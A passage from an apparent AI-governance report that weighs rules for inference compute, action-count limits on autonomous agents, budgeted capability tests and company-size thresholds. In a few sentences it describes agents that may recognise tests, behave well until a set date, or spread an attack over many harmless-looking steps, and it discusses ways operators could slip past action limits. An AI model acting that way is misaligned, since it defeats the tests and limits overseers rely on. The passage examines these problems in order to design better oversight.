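The ratings are one person's judgement, but a second rater assessed seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed exactly on five, and the second was one step more cautious on the other two. Ansari measures the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Kappa is 0.53 unweighted and 0.74 when weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones. With only seven ratings, a single different answer would change either figure considerably. The two disputed mechanisms concern signed records of agents' actions and the inspection of models' reasoning, so if the second rater is right, thirteen mechanisms are deployable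 and the ratings for token meters stay the same.

### Privacy and the length of records

The more a unit depends on the purpose of the requests, the more of their content a regulator has to read. A monthly total of chip-hours shows how much a customer computed, but not what the computation was about. Someone has to compare the prompts to decide whether a thousand requests served one task. Ansari writes that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to surveilling communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unsettled whether privacy laws such as the EU's would allow monitoring as detailed as enforcement needs.

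Counting is also harder across borders, because a person in one country may send a request to a company based in a second, which processes it in a third. Providers can usually show which region they routed a request to, but that doesn't prove where the chips were. A country would need better location records to get a total for its own territory, and help from other countries to get one for its own companies.

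Providers also delete records of what customers wrote, partly for the customers' protection. OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. Google's standard period is 90 days. A regulator trying to reconstruct a six-month task would often find the early requests gone. But providers can keep daily totals for years after deleting the text. If the law required a closer look only at accounts that reached a high total, providers would have to keep detailed records only for those few accounts.

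All of this assumes that the operator cooperates or depends on a company that does. Ansari judges that thirteen of the twenty mechanisms work adequately against an ordinary user with few resources, and that none does against a state that runs models on its own hardware. People who download a model and run it on their own machines also leave no record with any provider, so only limits on the chips themselves can constrain them. Scher and colleagues would supplement those limits with inspectors, cameras and repeat runs of the work that operators declare, but they warn that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous.

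## Rules that do not depend on counting a run

A regulator could limit how many actions an agent takes, test what a model can do, or impose duties on companies above a certain size. None of these rules requires measuring inference or limiting it in FLOP. But the regulator still has to define what each rule covers and for how long, so some of the questions about runs arise in another form.

### A limit on the number of actions

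Osogami proposes regulating agents by how long they act on their own. An action is an elementary step, such as producing a document, searching the web or calling another program. An agent's designers decide which actions it can take, so they can leave out any that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon. Taking a few of the remaining actions in a row is only slightly riskier than taking one. But nobody can be confident that a sequence of thousands or millions of actions, chosen by an agent to reach its goal, is safe.

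The limit therefore grows one action at a time. Osogami calls a sequence of actions acceptable if its risk of human extinction or irreversible global catastrophe is low, and strongly acceptable if that risk is very low. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, agents may take T actions in a row. An agent that reaches the limit before finishing its work shuts down or consults a person, and continues only under careful supervision.

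In earlier research on safe agents, whether an action is safe often depends on the state of the world when the agent takes it. Osogami thinks this approach is impractical for global catastrophes, because nobody can observe the whole state of the world or list the features that matter. But an agent can observe its own actions, and its designers know which actions are possible.

An appendix puts the reasoning in mathematical form. Let g(z) be an unknown risk score for a sequence z, which is acceptable if the score is zero or less. Osogami assumes that the scores of two sequences never differ by more than the distance d between them. If a known sequence z₀ scores −ε or lower, then any z within a distance ε of it is acceptable, because

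g(z) ≤ g(z₀) + d(z, z₀) ≤ −ε + ε = 0

Training thresholds can be justified the same way. If models trained with up to 10^24 FLOP are strongly acceptable, and a regulator measures distance in orders of magnitude with ε = 1, then models trained with up to 10^25 FLOP are acceptable. Osogami's example for actions starts with sequences of up to 1,000 steps and sets ε to one step, so the new limit is 1,001 steps.

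Osogami intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy, but raising the limit by one each time could almost stop it. If each increase needed a month of observation, raising the limit from 1,000 to 2,000 would take 83 years. A regulator could instead double the limit each time and pass a million in ten rounds, but each round would depend on a much stronger assumption about how slowly risk grows.

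For several agents, Osogami replaces the sequence with an action graph, which shows what each agent did and which results it passed to others. Graphs of N actions are acceptable once all graphs of N − 1 actions are strongly acceptable. A central controller can count the actions of the agents it directs, but agents that work together without one would have to tell each other what they have done.

Before deployment, a developer or operator would send the regulator a list of the actions the agent may take on its own, an autonomy limit with an explanation of how to measure it, and evidence that sequences of actions shorter than the limit are safe. The limits would differ by type of agent, since an agent that controls machinery poses different risks from one that makes pictures.

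### What the safety evidence would have to show

The argument assumes that no single action leads to catastrophe if the agent takes it when the world is in a strongly acceptable state, and that the shorter sequences leave the world in such a state. Osogami says both assumptions depend on empirical study.

Evidence for the second assumption is hard to get. An agent with 20 possible actions can combine them into about 10^13 different sequences of ten steps, so testers can try only a sample. Test results can also mislead. Suppose an agent spends 1,000 steps preparing an attack and launches it on the next. Under Osogami's assumptions, the world was already in an unsafe state after step 1,000, but an observer who looked only for damage would have recorded 1,000 safe steps. Osogami also warns that agents may recognise a test, or behave well until a set date. Either would make the evidence for short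 sequences look better than it is.

### Whether an action limit escapes the problem

An action limit does solve one problem that a marginal count of computation can't. Suppose an agent uses 10^21 FLOP to work out a 500-step plan for breaking into a network, and saves it. A second agent with 100 billion active parameters then carries out the plan, using 300 tokens per step. That takes 3 × 10^16 FLOP, about 30,000 times less than the planning, but it still takes 500 actions, so a limit of 400 would stop the second agent before it finished. Cache hits don't change the number of actions, and neither does learning to take each action with less thought.

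The limit is much weaker when the danger comes from the agent's reasoning. Osogami lists producing a document among the harmless single actions. An agent that used 10^22 FLOP to design a toxin and handed over the recipe would have taken one action, and a person could then make and use the toxin. The rule therefore suits agents that do the harmful work themselves. It would often miss the harms from solving one hard problem, which are the motivation for counting by task.

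Someone must also decide which actions count. Osogami suggests counting those with a tangible effect on the outside world, such as calls to other programs and contact with people, and leaving out single tokens and internal reasoning. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, the agents sent each other 2.7 million messages, so the graph has at least that many actions if messages count. It has only one action if only results handed to people count and the agents handed over nothing but the proof.

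It is just as unclear what counts as one action. An agent that runs a program it has written takes one action by a simple count, even if the program sends 10,000 emails. Osogami would not allow an agent to be deployed if its possible actions are so open-ended that nobody can ensure each is safe. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude most agents that write and run their own code, which are among the most useful ones.

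The proposal doesn't specify whether the count restarts after a person steps in. If the limit is 1,000 actions and each approval restarts the count, someone who clicks "continue" a thousand times lets the agent take another million actions. Restarting the count this way conflicts with Osogami's reasoning, which covers sequences that begin in conditions normally found without the agent. After 1,000 actions, the agent may have left programs, messages and new accounts behind. A restart would be justified only if the person had checked what the agent changed, but the proposal is based on the difficulty of observing the world that well.

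Memory also makes it unclear where one sequence ends and another begins. Suppose the limit is 1,000 actions, one agent takes 900 on Monday, and a second agent reads its notes and takes 900 more on Tuesday. An action graph joins the two sets of actions because results passed from one agent to the other, so the total is 1,800, which is over the limit. But if notes always join sequences, an assistant with a two-year memory has been in a single sequence for two years, and every action it took in that time counts toward the limit. If notes never join them, an operator can avoid the limit by ending each session at 999 actions and starting another.

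Osogami admits having no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. For example, one agent might post a list of weak passwords on a forum, where another company's agent finds and uses it. Neither operator knows that the two agents' actions belong in one graph. A rule about stored computation fails in the same way when a result arrives without a record of where it came from.

### Tests at a stated budget

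Testing what a model can do measures danger more directly than counting computation or actions. The tester also sets the limits of each run in advance. But the result holds only for the amount of inference the tester allowed, so tests run before release don't show what the model can do when it reasons for longer. Caparelli Piochi calls this an "evaluation staleness gap" and proposes evaluations that take the inference budget into account.

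The EU's code of practice partly does this. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers consider the computing resources they can reasonably expect to be available at inference. They also run lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's lifecycle, and can define those points by inference compute, among other things. They must update their report to the AI Office if extra inference compute changes the model's abilities enough to undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. If they make such a change deliberately, they must complete a full new assessment before offering the changed model to customers.

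Under the appendices of the official version, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), testers should draw out at least as much of the model's capability as the relevant wrongdoers could, and match the tools and surrounding software that customers are likely to use. They should also have enough computation for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, though the appendices don't set a number of tokens or FLOP.

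Matching what wrongdoers might spend could take a very large test budget. The code describes attackers who spend up to €1 million over several months, though it does so for another purpose, protecting models from theft. At $50 per million tokens, the rough estimate for OpenAI's mathematical work at public prices, €1 million would buy roughly 20 billion tokens. That is 200 times the largest budget that the UK's AISI gave agents in its simulated networks.

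The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the code's requirements with what eight AI companies report. The adjustments it lists include flexible token limits in tests of hacking, and results for five attempts in tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model passes such a test if any of its five attempts succeeds. If a hypothetical model has an independent 20 per cent chance of success on each attempt, it passes 67 per cent of the time with five attempts. A stated budget therefore has to include the number of attempts.

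It also has to settle several other points. The table shows how much they matter for a hypothetical budget of 10 million tokens, using the 50-request sessions described earlier.

| Choice | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads again from a cache | It counts, so the budget covers about 2 sessions | It doesn't count, so the budget covers 50 sessions |
| Five attempts | 10 million tokens each | 2 million tokens each |
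| A team of 100 agents | 10 million tokens each | 100,000 tokens each |
| Memory | The agent starts with none | The agent starts with a year of notes, which may have taken far more than 10 million tokens to produce |

Memory is the hardest of these to settle. The code's instruction to match expected use suggests testing with memory switched on if customers will have it. But every customer's agent gathers different notes, and notes can help or harm. A developer could test with an empty memory and with the best library of notes it can build, and publish both results, though a customer's agent may still learn something neither test covered.

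A customer can also use more tokens than any tester did. AISI found no plateau at 100 million tokens, so a model that fails at that budget might succeed at ten times as much. The code deals with this through a safety margin, which must allow for tests that underestimate what a model can do. To choose the margin, a developer needs to know how fast results improve with budget, which requires scores at several budgets, such as 1, 10 and 100 million tokens. Testing is therefore workable without a general definition of a run, as long as developers report those scores and state what each budget includes.

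### Duties based on a company's size

The third approach regulates companies and doesn't need to measure any particular model or agent. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, offers sample wording for such a law. It would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is only an illustration, and a law could count spending on computation alone.

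They argue in part that training compute has become hard to define. They ask whether a developer should count work twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved state. They warn that counting all the computation used to run models that keep learning would make a threshold too broad to separate strong models from weak ones. They also ask what should happen if a covered model discovers a better design and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Each state might answer these questions differently, and developers would have an incentive to stay just under the threshold.

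They also argue that many risks come from the company as a whole. A spy could steal a secret training method, an employee could sabotage safety systems, or a weak model that knows about biological weapons could work with a strong one that doesn't. A hundred small models running together may be as dangerous as one large model, even though each took little computation to train. Under their approach, a company would report regularly on any major new abilities it had found in its systems. It would not matter legally whether an update had produced a new model. They compare this to banking, where regulators supervise the whole institution because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

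A company might try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat firms under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such tricks would be obvious. They say they have no very good answer to another objection, that a rule for the largest developers will miss dangerous abilities if these spread to models well behind the frontier. California's legislators similarly acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need additional legislation.

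A further objection to using the sample wording as a rule about inference is that it covers spending on development, not on use. A hypothetical investment firm that spends $2 billion a year running another company's agents would have no duties. That sum would pay for more than 130 efforts the size of all OpenAI's work on famous mathematical problems, which is estimated to have cost $15 million.

A spending threshold still raises a counting question, but it is one of accounting. Suppose a company spends $900 million on development in the second half of 2026, $900 million in the first half of 2027, and nothing in the rest of either year. It spends $1.8 billion within twelve months but never passes $1 billion in a calendar year. If its agents learn while they serve customers, an accountant also has to decide how much of the computing bill is development. These problems are milder than those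 of counting runs, because companies already keep annual accounts and a firm far above the threshold gains little by moving a few invoices.

SB 53 applies a revenue test, but only to developers that its compute threshold already covers. Its most demanding duties fall on those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, according to the National Law Review. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators responded to opposition by raising the figure from $100 million and excluding models below the compute threshold.

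Revenue is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of AI activity. The newsletter post *More on SB 53* points out that the test uses the whole company's revenue, so a supermarket chain that trained one frontier model would have the heavier duties at once. A start-up that trained a more powerful model in 2026, with no revenue, and earned $2 billion in 2027 would not have those duties until January 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover the start-up in 2026 if it planned to spend more than $1 billion that year.

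### Keeping compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of this and still want to keep them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, treats training compute as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". It makes much the same argument as Heim and Koessler, including that a developer can estimate training compute before there is a model to test. Osogami would also keep training compute as one component of regulation, and Ansari calls thresholds necessary but not sufficient.

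Some error in the count is acceptable in a filter, because the filter only determines who gets a closer look. If a developer's estimate is too high, the result is an unnecessary assessment. Missing a model that needs assessment is more serious, because the later tests may then never happen. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding although its training probably took less than 10^26 FLOP.

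The filter also needs regular adjustment. The law journal article cites research finding that better methods have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. After three years, a developer could therefore match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That favours lowering the threshold if the dangers stay the same. But the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety chapter expect hundreds of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and want the Commission to consider raising the threshold or adding criteria based on capability.

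A hybrid rule, which Ball and Ramakrishnan describe as a sensible intermediate step, could reduce misses. Once a developer has trained one model above the threshold, the duties apply to all its risky activities, including its smaller models and how it uses them internally. o3-mini would then fall under the rules if OpenAI had any model above the threshold. A company that only trained small models on a rival's outputs would still escape, so the rule needs a second trigger, such as high spending or a worrying test result.

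Such a scheme could make limited use of inference compute, as one of the code's trigger points for new tests. For example, a provider might repeat its tests whenever it lets customers use ten times as many tokens on one task as before. The provider would still have to define a task, but an imperfect definition would only make a test come too early or too late. A rule that banned or licensed runs above a set size would need a much more exact definition, because an operator's right to continue would depend on it.
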